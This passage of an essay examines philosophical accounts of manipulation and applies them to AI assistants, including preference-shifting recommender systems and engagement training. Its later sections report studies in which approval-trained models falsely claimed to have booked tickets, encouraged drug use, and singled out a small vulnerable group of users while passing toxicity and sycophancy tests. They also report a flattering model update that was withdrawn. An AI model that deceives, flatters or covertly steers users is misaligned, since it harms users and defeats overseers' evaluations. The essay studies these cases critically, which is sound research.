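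Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello through both belief and emotion, giving him false beliefs about his wife and then stirring up his jealousy. Noggle illustrates manipulation through desire with a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Sulking can work through emotion without any false belief. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and on Gretel's turn Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. She already knew his preference, but the sulking makes her give it more weight than she should.

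Claudia Mills and Anne Barnhill have proposed versions of the same idea. Mills thinks a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. Barnhill adds that the influence typically leads people to fall short in ways that don't serve their interests. The helpful framing is probably not manipulative on her version.

The ideal setting also has to be ideal in somebody's opinion, and Noggle chose the influencer's. He was following the example of lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true. This lets him distinguish therapy from brainwashing. A psychologist who conditions a patient to want what the patient already thinks worthwhile is trying to move the lever the right way, and so is someone who describes starving children vividly enough to make a listener care. But it also means that a sincere fanatic can't manipulate anyone. Noggle accepted this, and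 said that such a person may be guilty of something worse. The result is uncomfortable when applied to technology companies, because engineers who honestly believed that everyone should spend ten hours a day with an assistant could use almost any trick to bring that about without manipulating anyone.

Cohen's counterexample is a beggar who follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop. He approaches the father at the counter, in front of the children, when the father's hand is already in his pocket. The father often gives to charity and wants to set a good example, so he gives. The beggar has planned every detail, but the father has no false belief, his sympathy is appropriate, and he acts on his own values. If this is manipulation, a manipulator doesn't have to lead anyone astray.

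### Pressure, mistakes and carelessness

In 1986, writing about medical consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She isn't convinced that she needs it and could still say no, but she agrees in order to stay on good terms with him. They called such cases manipulation. On this view, rational persuasion exerts no pressure, coercion exerts a great deal, and manipulation falls in between.

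The pressure account explains nagging and emotional blackmail, which the hidden-influence and trickery accounts handle badly. It doesn't explain the case of the buried rivals, since a list puts no pressure on anyone, though most of its supporters don't claim that all manipulation involves pressure. The scale of pressure is also unreliable. Cohen imagines a gang member who threatens to beat a man up unless he hands over his shoes, and a bored millionaire who offers a million dollars for them. The offer may be much harder to resist, yet only the gang member is coercing anyone.

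The company has made leaving harder by refusing to hand over the records, and it has also worded the sad farewell to make her feel the loss of them too strongly. In a 1996 paper, Noggle distinguishes corralling cattle from riding a horse, and he keeps the word "manipulation" for the riding. In his usage, only the wording manipulates her, because the rule about records is a form of corralling. Many people would call both manipulative, and the company probably wouldn't bother with one if it couldn't do the other.

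Noggle has since tried to explain trickery and pressure with a single account. In his book *Manipulation* (2025) he defends what he calls the Mistake Account, on which manipulators influence people by getting them to make mistakes. A trick produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure produces akrasia, the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. A woman who thinks the subscription is a waste of money but renews it on the ninth day of requests, just to have some peace, has probably made that mistake.

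She might instead have worked out that a small fee was worth paying for the quiet. Cohen supports this point with an example in which one parent wants to go camping and the other doesn't. While they discuss it, the first parent asks the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. The reluctant parent correctly judges that a wet weekend is now better than disappointing them. That parent understands exactly what has happened and makes no mistake, but still has good reason to be annoyed.

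Michael Klenk instead looks at the manipulator's attitude. On his account, manipulating people means influencing them without caring whether the method shows them reasons to do what the manipulator wants. This requires neither secrecy nor a wish to mislead, so his account fits a company that tests fifty versions of a message and keeps the one that sells best. The accurate comparison becomes a borderline case, since a company that uses it only because it sells, and would lie if lies sold better, doesn't care whether it gives people reasons.

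One of Cohen's examples against Gorin is also a problem for Klenk. Michael has excellent career advice for Rachel and plans to follow it himself. He knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his enthusiasm and gives the advice in a flat voice. Cohen thinks Michael is still manipulating her, even though he cares a great deal that she sees the reasons and is removing an obstacle to her seeing them.

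### Operating a person like a machine

Cohen concludes from these failures that manipulation has no strict definition. The word comes from the Latin for "hand". In its older sense, a surgeon manipulates a fracture and a worker manipulates heavy machinery. English speakers have also used the word for controlling other people's minds since at least 1828, and in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), Cohen argues that the older sense survives in this newer one. In ordinary life, argument is thoroughly mixed with other kinds of influence, and people don't remark on most of the mixtures. But as the features of an influence change, people at some point begin to see it as manipulation. According to Cohen, they then see one person as operating another like a machine. He calls this metaphor "mechanification" and thinks it makes the concept what it is.

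Cohen (2025) thinks cases of manipulation resemble one another loosely, much as chess, football and patience are all games though no single feature makes them so. *Manipulation*, Cohen's chapter on the concept's anatomy, lists ten features. Four concern the influencer: what kind of intention he has, how strong it is, whether he acts for his own sake, and whether he makes the target a pawn in a larger plan. Four concern how the influence works: whether it gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological weakness, bypasses or subverts her rational control, and stays hidden. The other two are the effect on the target and how little influence people expect in that situation. No feature is necessary, but the more of them a case has, the more typical it is.

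This explains why a lie need not be manipulative. In Cohen's example, a stranger asks a man in a foul mood the way to the market. The man knows but says "No clue!" to get rid of the stranger. On Noggle's 1996 account, every lie is manipulation. Cohen thinks this one is not, because the man has no interest in the stranger's mind and no use for him, whereas a manipulator studies his target and gives her a role in his plans.

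The feature about expectations matters for AI. People expect flattery from a car salesman but not from a doctor, so the same flattery seems more manipulative when it comes from the doctor. An assistant that the businesswoman consults about her sister has come to resemble the doctor, even if the company's sales department writes some of what it tells her.

Critics of transhumanism fear that people will become objects, and Cohen's account of manipulation comes closer to stating that fear than any other philosophical account. Lewis's image of people as artefacts and Heidegger's image of them as stock describe a whole civilisation, but Cohen's metaphor can be applied to a single conversation. People can use it to ask whether a particular influence treats someone as a mechanism, and which features make it seem so.

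Yet he concludes that manipulation is "not even typically bad", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and a view most critics would reject. His examples come from an ordinary morning. A man sets his alarm clock ten minutes fast to get himself out of bed. He brushes his teeth with toothpaste that contains a useless white pigment, because white suggests cleanliness. When his daughter won't get dressed, he tells her that beating him to it would prove she was grown up. He gives his grumpy landlord a broad smile. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other when argument would fail or make things worse. He argues that something so necessary to a good life can't be bad in itself.

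Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, also denies that treating people as mechanisms must be disrespectful. He argues that it differs from treating them as objects, and that manipulation often serves respect, as when politeness spares someone's feelings or protects her privacy. Treating someone as a mechanism may be like a physiotherapist treating a patient's leg as a lever without forgetting that it belongs to a person. To justify the fear of becoming an object, one must therefore show that others have stopped seeing people as anything but mechanisms, not just that they sometimes treat them that way.

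Cohen's claim that manipulation is typically harmless depends partly on how broadly he defines it. If toothpaste and cheerful greetings count as manipulation, then most manipulation is harmless, just as most injuries are minor if every scratch counts as an injury. His harmless cases also tend to involve people who can manipulate each other in similar ways. The landlord can smile too, and the daughter will soon be manipulating her father. But the businesswoman has no comparable way to manipulate a company that holds years of her records.

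Cohen's reliance on perception creates another difficulty. If influence is manipulation only when people see it as the operation of a machine, the best-hidden cases won't count, because no one notices them. Cohen could reply that the test is how the influence would look to someone who knew all the facts. That seems right, but hardly anyone knows all the facts about how an AI assistant influences people.

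### How the accounts judge the subscription

None of these philosophers assessed the businesswoman's subscription, but their definitions seem to imply the following answers about whether each tactic is manipulative. The first row uses the loose reading of "bypassing", since almost nothing would be manipulative under the strict one.

| Account | Accurate comparison | Sad farewell | Buried rivals | Daily requests | Helpful framing |
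|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Failing to track reasons (Gorin) | Yes, because of the motive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interfering with her response to reasons (Renzo) | No | Yes | Yes | If she renews for the wrong reason | If she renews for the wrong reason |
| Trickery (Noggle in 1996) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
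| Pressure (Faden and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mistake Account (Noggle in 2025) | No | Yes | Yes | If she gives in against her better judgement | No |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | If the company didn't care whether it informed her | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if the company chose it to make her reasons clear |
| Operating a person as a mechanism (Cohen) | Hardly | Strongly | Strongly | Somewhat | Slightly |

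Secretly biased lists are an uncontroversial example of manipulation by an AI assistant. Only the pressure account doesn't count secretly ranking rivals low as manipulation, and few of its supporters meant it to cover every case. If an assistant's farewell makes the user sad, only the hidden-influence account doesn't count it as manipulation, because the user can see it happening. A company that followed that account could be open about its methods and keep making people sad.

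The accounts disagree about the daily requests because these are made openly, and how bad they are depends on their effect on her. In the case of the helpful framing, they disagree about whether a good aim can excuse the method. Noggle judges influence mainly by the state of mind the influencer is trying to produce in the target. Cohen thinks that neither the method nor the intended state of mind can alone determine whether influence is manipulative. He says a person may deserve to feel guilty, and someone else may still rub it in manipulatively.

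The dispute continues. *Manipulation*, an editorial by De Marco and Davies for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, introduces a debate in which Noggle and Cohen each set out a view and answer the other. De Marco and Davies planned the debate for September 2026 and commentaries by four more philosophers for March 2027.

### What makes manipulation wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's vanity to find a bomb before it explodes has probably done the right thing. Many say manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Marcia Baron, more leniently, holds that people should presume manipulation to be wrong, but that the presumption sometimes fails altogether, as when a footballer feints to the left.

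There are three main explanations of why manipulation is wrong, and manipulation that helps its target is a good test of them. Suppose a woman decides, after long thought, to leave an abusive partner. A few weeks later she is tempted to go back, and a friend stops her by exaggerating how disappointed everyone would be.

If manipulation is wrong because it harms people, the friend has done nothing wrong, since the woman is safer. Most people would agree that the friend acted well on the whole, but they would also say that an honest way of stopping her would have been better. Harm can't explain why, though it does explain why some manipulation is so much worse than the rest. An abuser who makes his partner doubt her own memory, for example, harms her as well as insulting her reason.

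The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general argument from welfare. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), he says that manipulators replace people's choices about their own lives with the choices of outsiders, who usually lack important information that those people have. This is a good reason to distrust even kind manipulators, who are often wrong about what would help. But the argument grows weaker as the outsider learns more. An assistant that has read the businesswoman's letters for five years may predict better than she can which supplier will let her down. If ignorance were the only objection to manipulation, the company could answer it by collecting more data.

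The second explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy. Joseph Raz, whose conditions of autonomy Danaher used, says that coercion takes away a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The friend is a difficult case for this explanation too, because she protected a decision the woman had made for herself. A defender of the explanation can say that the friend reduced the woman's autonomy for one evening but increased it over her life. That would explain both the regret and the approval, but it would not satisfy people who think that nobody may reduce another person's autonomy, even to increase it later.

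Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She argues that manipulators usually leave the choice to their targets and rely on them to make it. She also denies that an autonomous person would refuse all manipulation, because courtship is full of it and may even need it. Her point about courtship is persuasive, but her point about choice is less so. A woman who picks from a rigged list still chooses, but she has less control over whether she gets what she wants, and that control is a large part of what people value in choosing.

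The remaining explanation is that a manipulator treats a person as a thing. It draws on Immanuel Kant's rule that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. The rule still allows people to use each other. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, but the driver has agreed to the trip and has his own reasons for making it. Manipulators don't deal with their targets on those terms. Mills says they care about reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason that works suits them as well as a sound one. In a 1996 paper, Noggle similarly argues that people try to believe what is true and do what they think best, and that someone who deliberately thwarts this treats them as less than persons.

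Renzo's version of Kant's rule is more exact than one that permits only reasoned argument, which would forbid comforting a friend or appealing to a reader's pity. A manipulator uses a person's ability to act for reasons and turns it against her, whereas a thief who pushes her aside uses her body. For Kant, that ability makes people ends in themselves, so manipulation is an especially clear breach of his rule. Renzo extends this to the well-meaning friend, who has made the woman's happiness her own goal but hasn't treated the woman as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

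This explains the regret better than harm does, and it doesn't depend on adding up autonomy over a lifetime. It also explains why people often feel insulted when they discover that someone has manipulated them for their own good. But it does little to show how serious the insult is. The friend who exaggerated and the company that buried its rivals would both break the rule, and anyone who argues that the company behaved worse has to appeal to harm and power again.

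Sophie Gibert rejects all three explanations. She thinks that manipulation is not wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, the manipulator always violates some other right. She would then have to identify that right in every wrongful case, which is easy for fraud but difficult for someone who sulks to get their way. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, objects that her examples of innocent manipulation come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people dispute whether such tactics are acceptable.

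### Nudges and framing for a person's own good

Governments and employers also try to influence people for their own good. Richard Thaler and Sunstein used "nudge" to mean a subtle, non-coercive influence introduced deliberately to help people choose better. For example, a cafeteria manager can put the salad at eye level. A surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation can say that 90% of patients survive it rather than that 10% die. This kind of rewording swayed even physicians in the study that Bostrom and Ord cite.

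Defenders of nudges point out that some framing is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate must still give one first. They argue that if people can't escape this kind of influence, choosing the version that helps them isn't manipulative.

The usual reply is that people can't avoid influencing one another by accident, but this doesn't permit them to do it on purpose. The standard example is a man on his way to a job interview in a crowded underground train, where he is bound to bump into other passengers. He notices a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just before it closes. He can't excuse this by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

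The reply defeats the argument from inevitability, but it doesn't show that nudges are wrong. The man on the train could have stood still, whereas the cafeteria manager has to put the food somewhere. Once she knows that position affects what people eat, any arrangement is a choice, even if she leaves it to chance. The man also meant to hurt his rival, while the manager hopes her customers will eat well. The important questions are therefore which considerations guided her and whether customers can easily choose something else.

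Noggle has argued that the cafeteria nudge is a trick because it makes people respond to a feature of the food that doesn't matter. Cohen replies that someone with a short lunch break who takes the decent salad in front of him is behaving sensibly. Cohen is surely right about lunch, but a patient deciding whether to have an operation has good reason to study both the survival rate and the death rate, and the surgeon has time to explain them. A surgeon who gives only the survival rate may lead her to the right decision, but does so by managing her fear instead of discussing it with her.

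An assistant can also help people by leaving things out. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) examines a persuader with a sincere and reasonable belief who omits a true fact because he suspects it would mislead his listener. If the businesswoman tends to overlook what happens when an offer ends, leaving out a rival's low introductory price could save her money. But she can't tell this omission from the burying of rivals, because in both cases she sees only a list with something missing. The difference lies in the company's reasons, which can change from one quarter to the next.

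The company could tell her what it was doing. A surgeon can explain that he gives the survival rate first because the death rate frightens people, and many patients would thank him and ask for both. Burying rivals would lose most of its effect once the company admitted it. Whether an influence still works once the person knows about it is therefore a useful test of whether it respects her. The test is imperfect, because people can also go along with a daily request that they fully understand. It is least reliable with someone the assistant has already taught to trust its judgement over her own, since she may no longer object to anything it discloses.

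## How a learning system can change what its users want

An AI assistant could lead users to trust it over their own judgement without anyone at the company planning it. Companies often train AI systems to raise a score, such as the number of clicks, the approval users express or the minutes they stay. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises that score. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a system can raise its score by changing its users.

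### Russell's argument

Suppose a company trains an algorithm to get as many clicks as it can. The algorithm can learn what each person likes and supply more of it. It can also change people so that they click more, because what people see today affects what they will click on next month, and some people are easier to keep clicking than others. In the World Economic Forum interview *What is AI?* (2022), Russell says that an algorithm gets the most clicks by showing each person a series of items that gradually makes him "somebody else", who is easier to tempt with later items.

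The algorithm can change what users want without a concept of preference, because training only has to try many sequences of content and reinforce the ones that led to more clicks. Each item may have a tiny effect, but a heavy user sees hundreds a day.

The argument also applies to approval. Russell points out that a system can satisfy people's preferences by changing those preferences to fit the way things already are, which he thinks politicians are good at. People changed in this way may not object, because someone whose feed has led him to extreme politics usually believes he was deluded before and now sees clearly.

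A system can learn to change what its users want only if what it shows them affects what they later want, and what they want affects its score. Training must also credit an early item for later clicks, so the outcome depends on how far ahead the system counts clicks.

### Ten items over lunch

Suppose the businesswoman's assistant picks ten items for her lunch break, and its score is the value she gets from them. She values each news item at 0.6 and each outrage clip at 0.5. Every clip she watches raises the value of the next one by 0.1, up to 0.9, while news stays at 0.6.

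A short-sighted system, which counts only the next item, compares 0.6 with 0.5 and shows news all ten times, earning 6.0. A system that plans for the whole lunch shows only clips, which earn 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and then 0.9 six times, for a total of 8.0. The planning system is 0.1 behind after the first clip, level at 1.8 after the third, and ahead from then on.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) states this in general form. In a simplified version of its notation, θₜ stands for a person's preferences at step t, along with beliefs and moods that affect her judgement. The system takes an action aₜ and receives a reward R(aₜ, θₜ), which depends on both the action and the preferences. The action also helps determine θₜ₊₁, her preferences at the next step.

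The short-sighted system picks the action with the highest R(aₜ, θₜ). The planning system picks the sequence of actions with the highest total, R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + … + R(a₁₀, θ₁₀). It can increase that total by choosing better items for the woman as she is, or by changing θ so that the items are worth more to her. Most AI training methods treat θ as fixed, but the system's actions can still change it.

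Carroll and colleagues also consider a simple case in which a person can have one of two sets of preferences, and the system can move her from one to the other but not back. They prove that if the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, changing her preferences is the best policy over a long enough period. In the lunch example, the long-run averages would be 0.9 with the change and 0.6 without it.

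Which system served the woman better depends on whether we use the preferences she had when she sat down or those she had when she got up. The clips were worth 5.0 by her earlier preferences and 9.0 by her later ones, while the news would have been worth 6.0 by either. The goal "satisfy her preferences" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify which preferences count. Learning more about her would not settle this, since the example already assumes that the system knows exactly what she values at every moment.

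Engineers could prevent some slow manipulation by making every system short-sighted, but such systems would also overlook harm that develops slowly. If the woman sees two clips by accident, the next is worth 0.7 to her, and a short-sighted system will show her clips from then on. Carroll and colleagues add the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the user's trust in the platform. A system that counts only the next click ignores that loss of trust, which is partly why YouTube explored longer planning.

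### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for judging a system whose users' preferences change. The table applies them to the lunch example, assuming that without the assistant the woman would have read the news and kept her original tastes.

| What the system should satisfy | Its choice at lunch | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment, added up | Clips | Rewards making her easier to please |
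| Her final preferences | Clips | Ignores everything she wanted before |
| Her first preferences | News | Can hold her to wishes she would have outgrown |
| The preferences she would have had without the system | News | Gives up on helping her to improve on them |
| Her preferences at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | News | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
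| Her present preferences about the next item only | News | Misses slow harms, such as lost trust |
| One set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, none of which may judge her worse off than without the system | News | May permit only doing nothing |

A system has the most freedom to change what users want when it is judged only by the preferences they end up with. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man called Bob, who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist but would be glad of it afterwards. If only his final preferences count, the system should convert him. They think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this rule, because people judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or an authoritative tone may already have influenced them.

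A system that acts only on a user's initial preferences has no direct reason to change his later ones, which makes it seem safer. But a therapy chatbot designed this way would keep encouraging a patient's unhealthy habits of thought if he had approved of them at the start. It could even change him in a way he would come to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. His assistant encourages him, and he becomes a poet but can't stand the life. If the assistant follows his initial preferences, it should still try to keep him writing poetry.

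We can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change in what someone wants is good. Five of the eight rules choose news for the businesswoman, which seems reassuring when the alternative is the clips. But if the clips were string quartets and the numbers stayed the same, those five rules would still keep her reading the news, even though most people would be pleased if she learned to love quartets. Carroll and colleagues make this point about Bob too, by showing that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome.

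Russell accepts that a ban on changing preferences would fail. He says that reading the *Financial Times* changes people's preferences, and that nobody wants people to remain newborn babies. He thinks that university usually improves people and that cults don't, but he has no general test to tell such cases apart and has asked moral philosophers for help.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat influence as natural and unavoidable. They object to the last rule in the table because doing nothing always satisfies it, so a system that followed it would often do nothing. They would instead limit how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from a baseline and require, among other things, that the person later endorse the outcome.

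The limit would work well in the lunch example. If the assistant could raise the value of clips by no more than 0.2, it could show only two. Those would score 1.1 and two news items would score 1.2, so showing clips would no longer give the higher score. Later endorsement would be a much weaker safeguard, because a woman who has come to value clips at 0.9 will probably be glad she watched them.

But the same limit would stop the quartets, and somebody has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this choice is a value judgement. They suggest, for example, comparing a teaching system with a human tutor, and note that leaving people alone is a poor baseline for those already addicted.

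### Training on what users approve of

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval would produce manipulation. The researchers started with a small language model that its makers had already trained to be safe. Other models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model towards the conversations rated up and away from those rated down, then repeated the process with the new version.

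Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model told users it had booked their tickets, or asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying a cigarette, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users open to this kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from information about their characters, and it treated the other 98% properly. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original.

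Safeguards only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's test scores. Filtering out bad conversations with another model stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users and built the weakness into them. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to find such a weakness during training, but not how common the weakness is among real people. It also supports only part of Russell's argument, because the model exploited a desire for drugs that some users already had, and did not have to create one. When the researchers trained for rewards up to ten steps ahead, harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attributed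 this to unstable training, but the experiment still does not show that a model would learn to change people over a long period.

A milder version soon appeared in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the product's main model, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. The company concluded that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research showing that training a model to be warm can also make it more sycophantic and less accurate, and that models often become more sycophantic when they have earlier conversations to draw on. Both findings bear on the businesswoman's assistant, which is meant to be friendly and to remember everything.

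*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of training for engagement. It describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested eight of them on the public in week-long trials, and seven increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth (roughly how many people used the characters on a given day) and 19.4% in depth (how much those people used them).

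Each round of training optimized only the next reply, so no version was trained to plan further ahead. But the engineers released each version, collected new conversations and trained the next version on them. Training on conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% more depth than training on older conversations. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had warned that repeated retraining might favour strategies that work over the long term even when each step is short-sighted, and Meta's process has that structure.

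The results don't show that the chatbot changed what anyone wanted. The figures would be the same if people simply enjoyed it more, and a week is a short time to detect a change in taste. Meta was also fairly cautious about using approval. It relied mainly on the judgements of trained annotators, because signals from users were noisy, and used predictions of a thumbs up or a further message only to select training examples. One version scored unusually well on Meta's own reward model but reduced depth by 2.9% and used far too many emojis.

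Many researchers want models to learn from each user separately. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a model trained on average preferences suits nobody well. If 60% of people like blunt answers and 40% like careful ones, such a model will be blunt with everyone. Gârbacea wants models to keep learning from what each person says, edits and engages with, and thinks safety limits that apply to everyone would make manipulation manageable.

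That is a benefit, but personal training also removes a protection. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A model that learns from the businesswoman can pick up tricks that work on her in particular. General limits can catch a chatbot that recommends drugs, but they are less likely to catch one that remarks on the weather in New York.

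### Whether a machine can manipulate without meaning to

Some philosophers define manipulation as intentional, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. Carroll, Chan and colleagues avoid the question of machine minds by describing manipulation through four features:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person would increase the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** people can understand the system as planning, or reasoning about, how its behaviour affects some objective.
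- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to influence her.
- **Harm:** she is worse off than she would otherwise have been.

One way to test for intent is to change an action's effects and see whether the system adapts. If clips no longer affected the woman's tastes, a planning system that knew this would show her news from the start. When it does show her clips, it does so because they change her tastes, and in this limited sense it intends the change. A short-sighted system that had started showing clips by accident would keep showing them, because it responds only to what she likes now. She might end up with the same tastes under either system, but a definition of manipulation that requires intent would cover only the planning system.

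The other features have problems too. A system may have an incentive to influence someone but never discover it, or it may copy manipulative language from novels without any incentive to do so. Judging harm again requires a baseline. As for covertness, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, raise the familiar problem of guilt trips, which can be manipulative without being hidden. Carroll, Chan and colleagues would use the term "coercion" for influence that a person notices and doesn't accept, but that seems too strong a word for a chatbot's sad farewell.

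An alternative is to treat the designer as the manipulator. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that lawyers could infer an AI system's intention from that of its designers or users, or from the product's purpose. They could also ask what effects were foreseeable, as in negligence cases. Asking about foreseeability is more promising than looking for a plan. Since 2025, a company that trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings can hardly claim that flattery was unforeseeable. Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness about reasons supports much the same conclusion.

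The two approaches are mostly compatible. The four features help an engineer find out what a system is doing, while the focus on designers helps identify who should be held responsible for it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues themselves insist that designers remain responsible. The approaches lead to different conclusions when a system manipulates people in a way its designers could not reasonably have foreseen. The four features might all be present, but there would be no human manipulator. Such cases should become rarer as researchers publish more of these failures.

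### Users who resist

A sceptic can reply that the woman in the lunch example is unrealistically passive, because she watches whatever the assistant shows her, never leaves, and has no other influences on her taste. Small changes to these assumptions remove the incentive. If she skips half the clips, even a clip she would value at 0.9 earns an average of 0.45, so news is always better. If she stops using the assistant after three clips, it earns 1.8 instead of the 6.0 it could have earned from news. If talking to her friends returns her taste to normal between items, no clip is worth more than 0.5.

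Some real users resist a system's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and a co-author, 2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their preferences. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them, stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. Many of them suspected that the company had designed the flattery to keep them using the chatbot.

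The sceptic can also explain a feed full of outrage without supposing that it has changed its users. If outrage already gets more clicks than news, a system that looks only at immediate clicks will show more of it, even if what users want stays the same. People who post also adapt to what gets attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* notes that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention, and it attributes many of the faults of social media to the combination of algorithms and human behaviour.

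Russell concedes that his claim about what the algorithms have learned rests on mathematical models, and that the data needed to settle the matter are inaccessible because social media companies hold them. A study by Russell, Carroll and others used simulated users, and CITRIS, a research institute at the University of California, reports it as showing that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" their users.

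These points weaken any claim that feeds have already transformed whole populations, but they do less to show that the incentive is harmless. Mollabagher and the co-author also cite evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely. The users who complained about flattery were the ones who had noticed it, and a system that can tell its users apart doesn't need to influence most of them.

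Suppose the assistant has a hundred customers, of whom 98 skip half the clips and two watch everything. The best plan is to show news to the 98 and clips to the other two, which earns 604 in total, compared with 600 for showing everyone news. The company would lose little by forgoing the extra 4, but a rise of less than 1% is also unlikely to alert it to what the assistant is doing to those two customers.

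## Measured effects of AI on what people believe and choose

A company can see that its customers are using an AI assistant more without knowing whether the assistant has changed them or merely pleased them. To find out, researchers have to study the customers themselves. A businesswoman's assistant might change what she believes (that a rival product is unreliable), what she prefers (quick deals over long lunches with clients) or what she chooses (to renew her subscription). It might also weaken her judgment, so that she stops noticing when its advice is bad.

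To support their claim, critics need evidence that whoever runs an AI system can change people's choices or preferences while bypassing their judgement, or that using the system weakens that judgement. A change of belief alone isn't enough, since good newspapers also change beliefs. For people to become artefacts in C. S. Lewis's sense, the effects would also have to last. Most experiments have measured beliefs, and only a few minutes after a conversation.

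### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure manipulation separately from other persuasion. They work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro. They counted influence as manipulative if it bypassed people's ability to reason, and they measured the method and the result separately. Another language model searched Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The researchers then recorded whether people changed their minds or took action.

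The 10,101 participants lived in the United States, Britain and India. Each gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Some then turned over cards that favoured one side. Others chatted with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to win them over to one side. In one version they told Gemini to use manipulative cues, and in the other not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The table gives the share of people who started on the opposite side and ended up on the favoured one.

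| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden aim | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

People's choices changed less than their opinions. About 34% of people signed a petition after reading the cards, compared with 39% or 40% after talking to the AI. In the investment task, 52% of the card readers staked a small bonus, compared with 60% to 62% of those who talked to the AI. Participants staked the bonus on the mix of funds they had settled on, so the difference may reflect confidence in their choice more than obedience to the AI. About one person in ten in each group gave up bonus money for a trial of a supplement.

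In the policy chats, Gemini used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not, but the two versions changed about the same number of minds. Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change in people's views, while casting doubt on other people and institutions was correlated with more. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

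The list of cues also omits leaving out one side of the case. An assistant that secretly hides its owner's rivals is acting wrongly under almost every philosophical account of manipulation, and both versions of Gemini, as well as the cards, did something similar. The experiment therefore compares talking with reading, and it had no assistant that presented both sides fairly. It does show that an operator can steer people without asking the model to use manipulative tactics. Giving the model an aim and not disclosing it was nearly as effective, at least on policy and investment.

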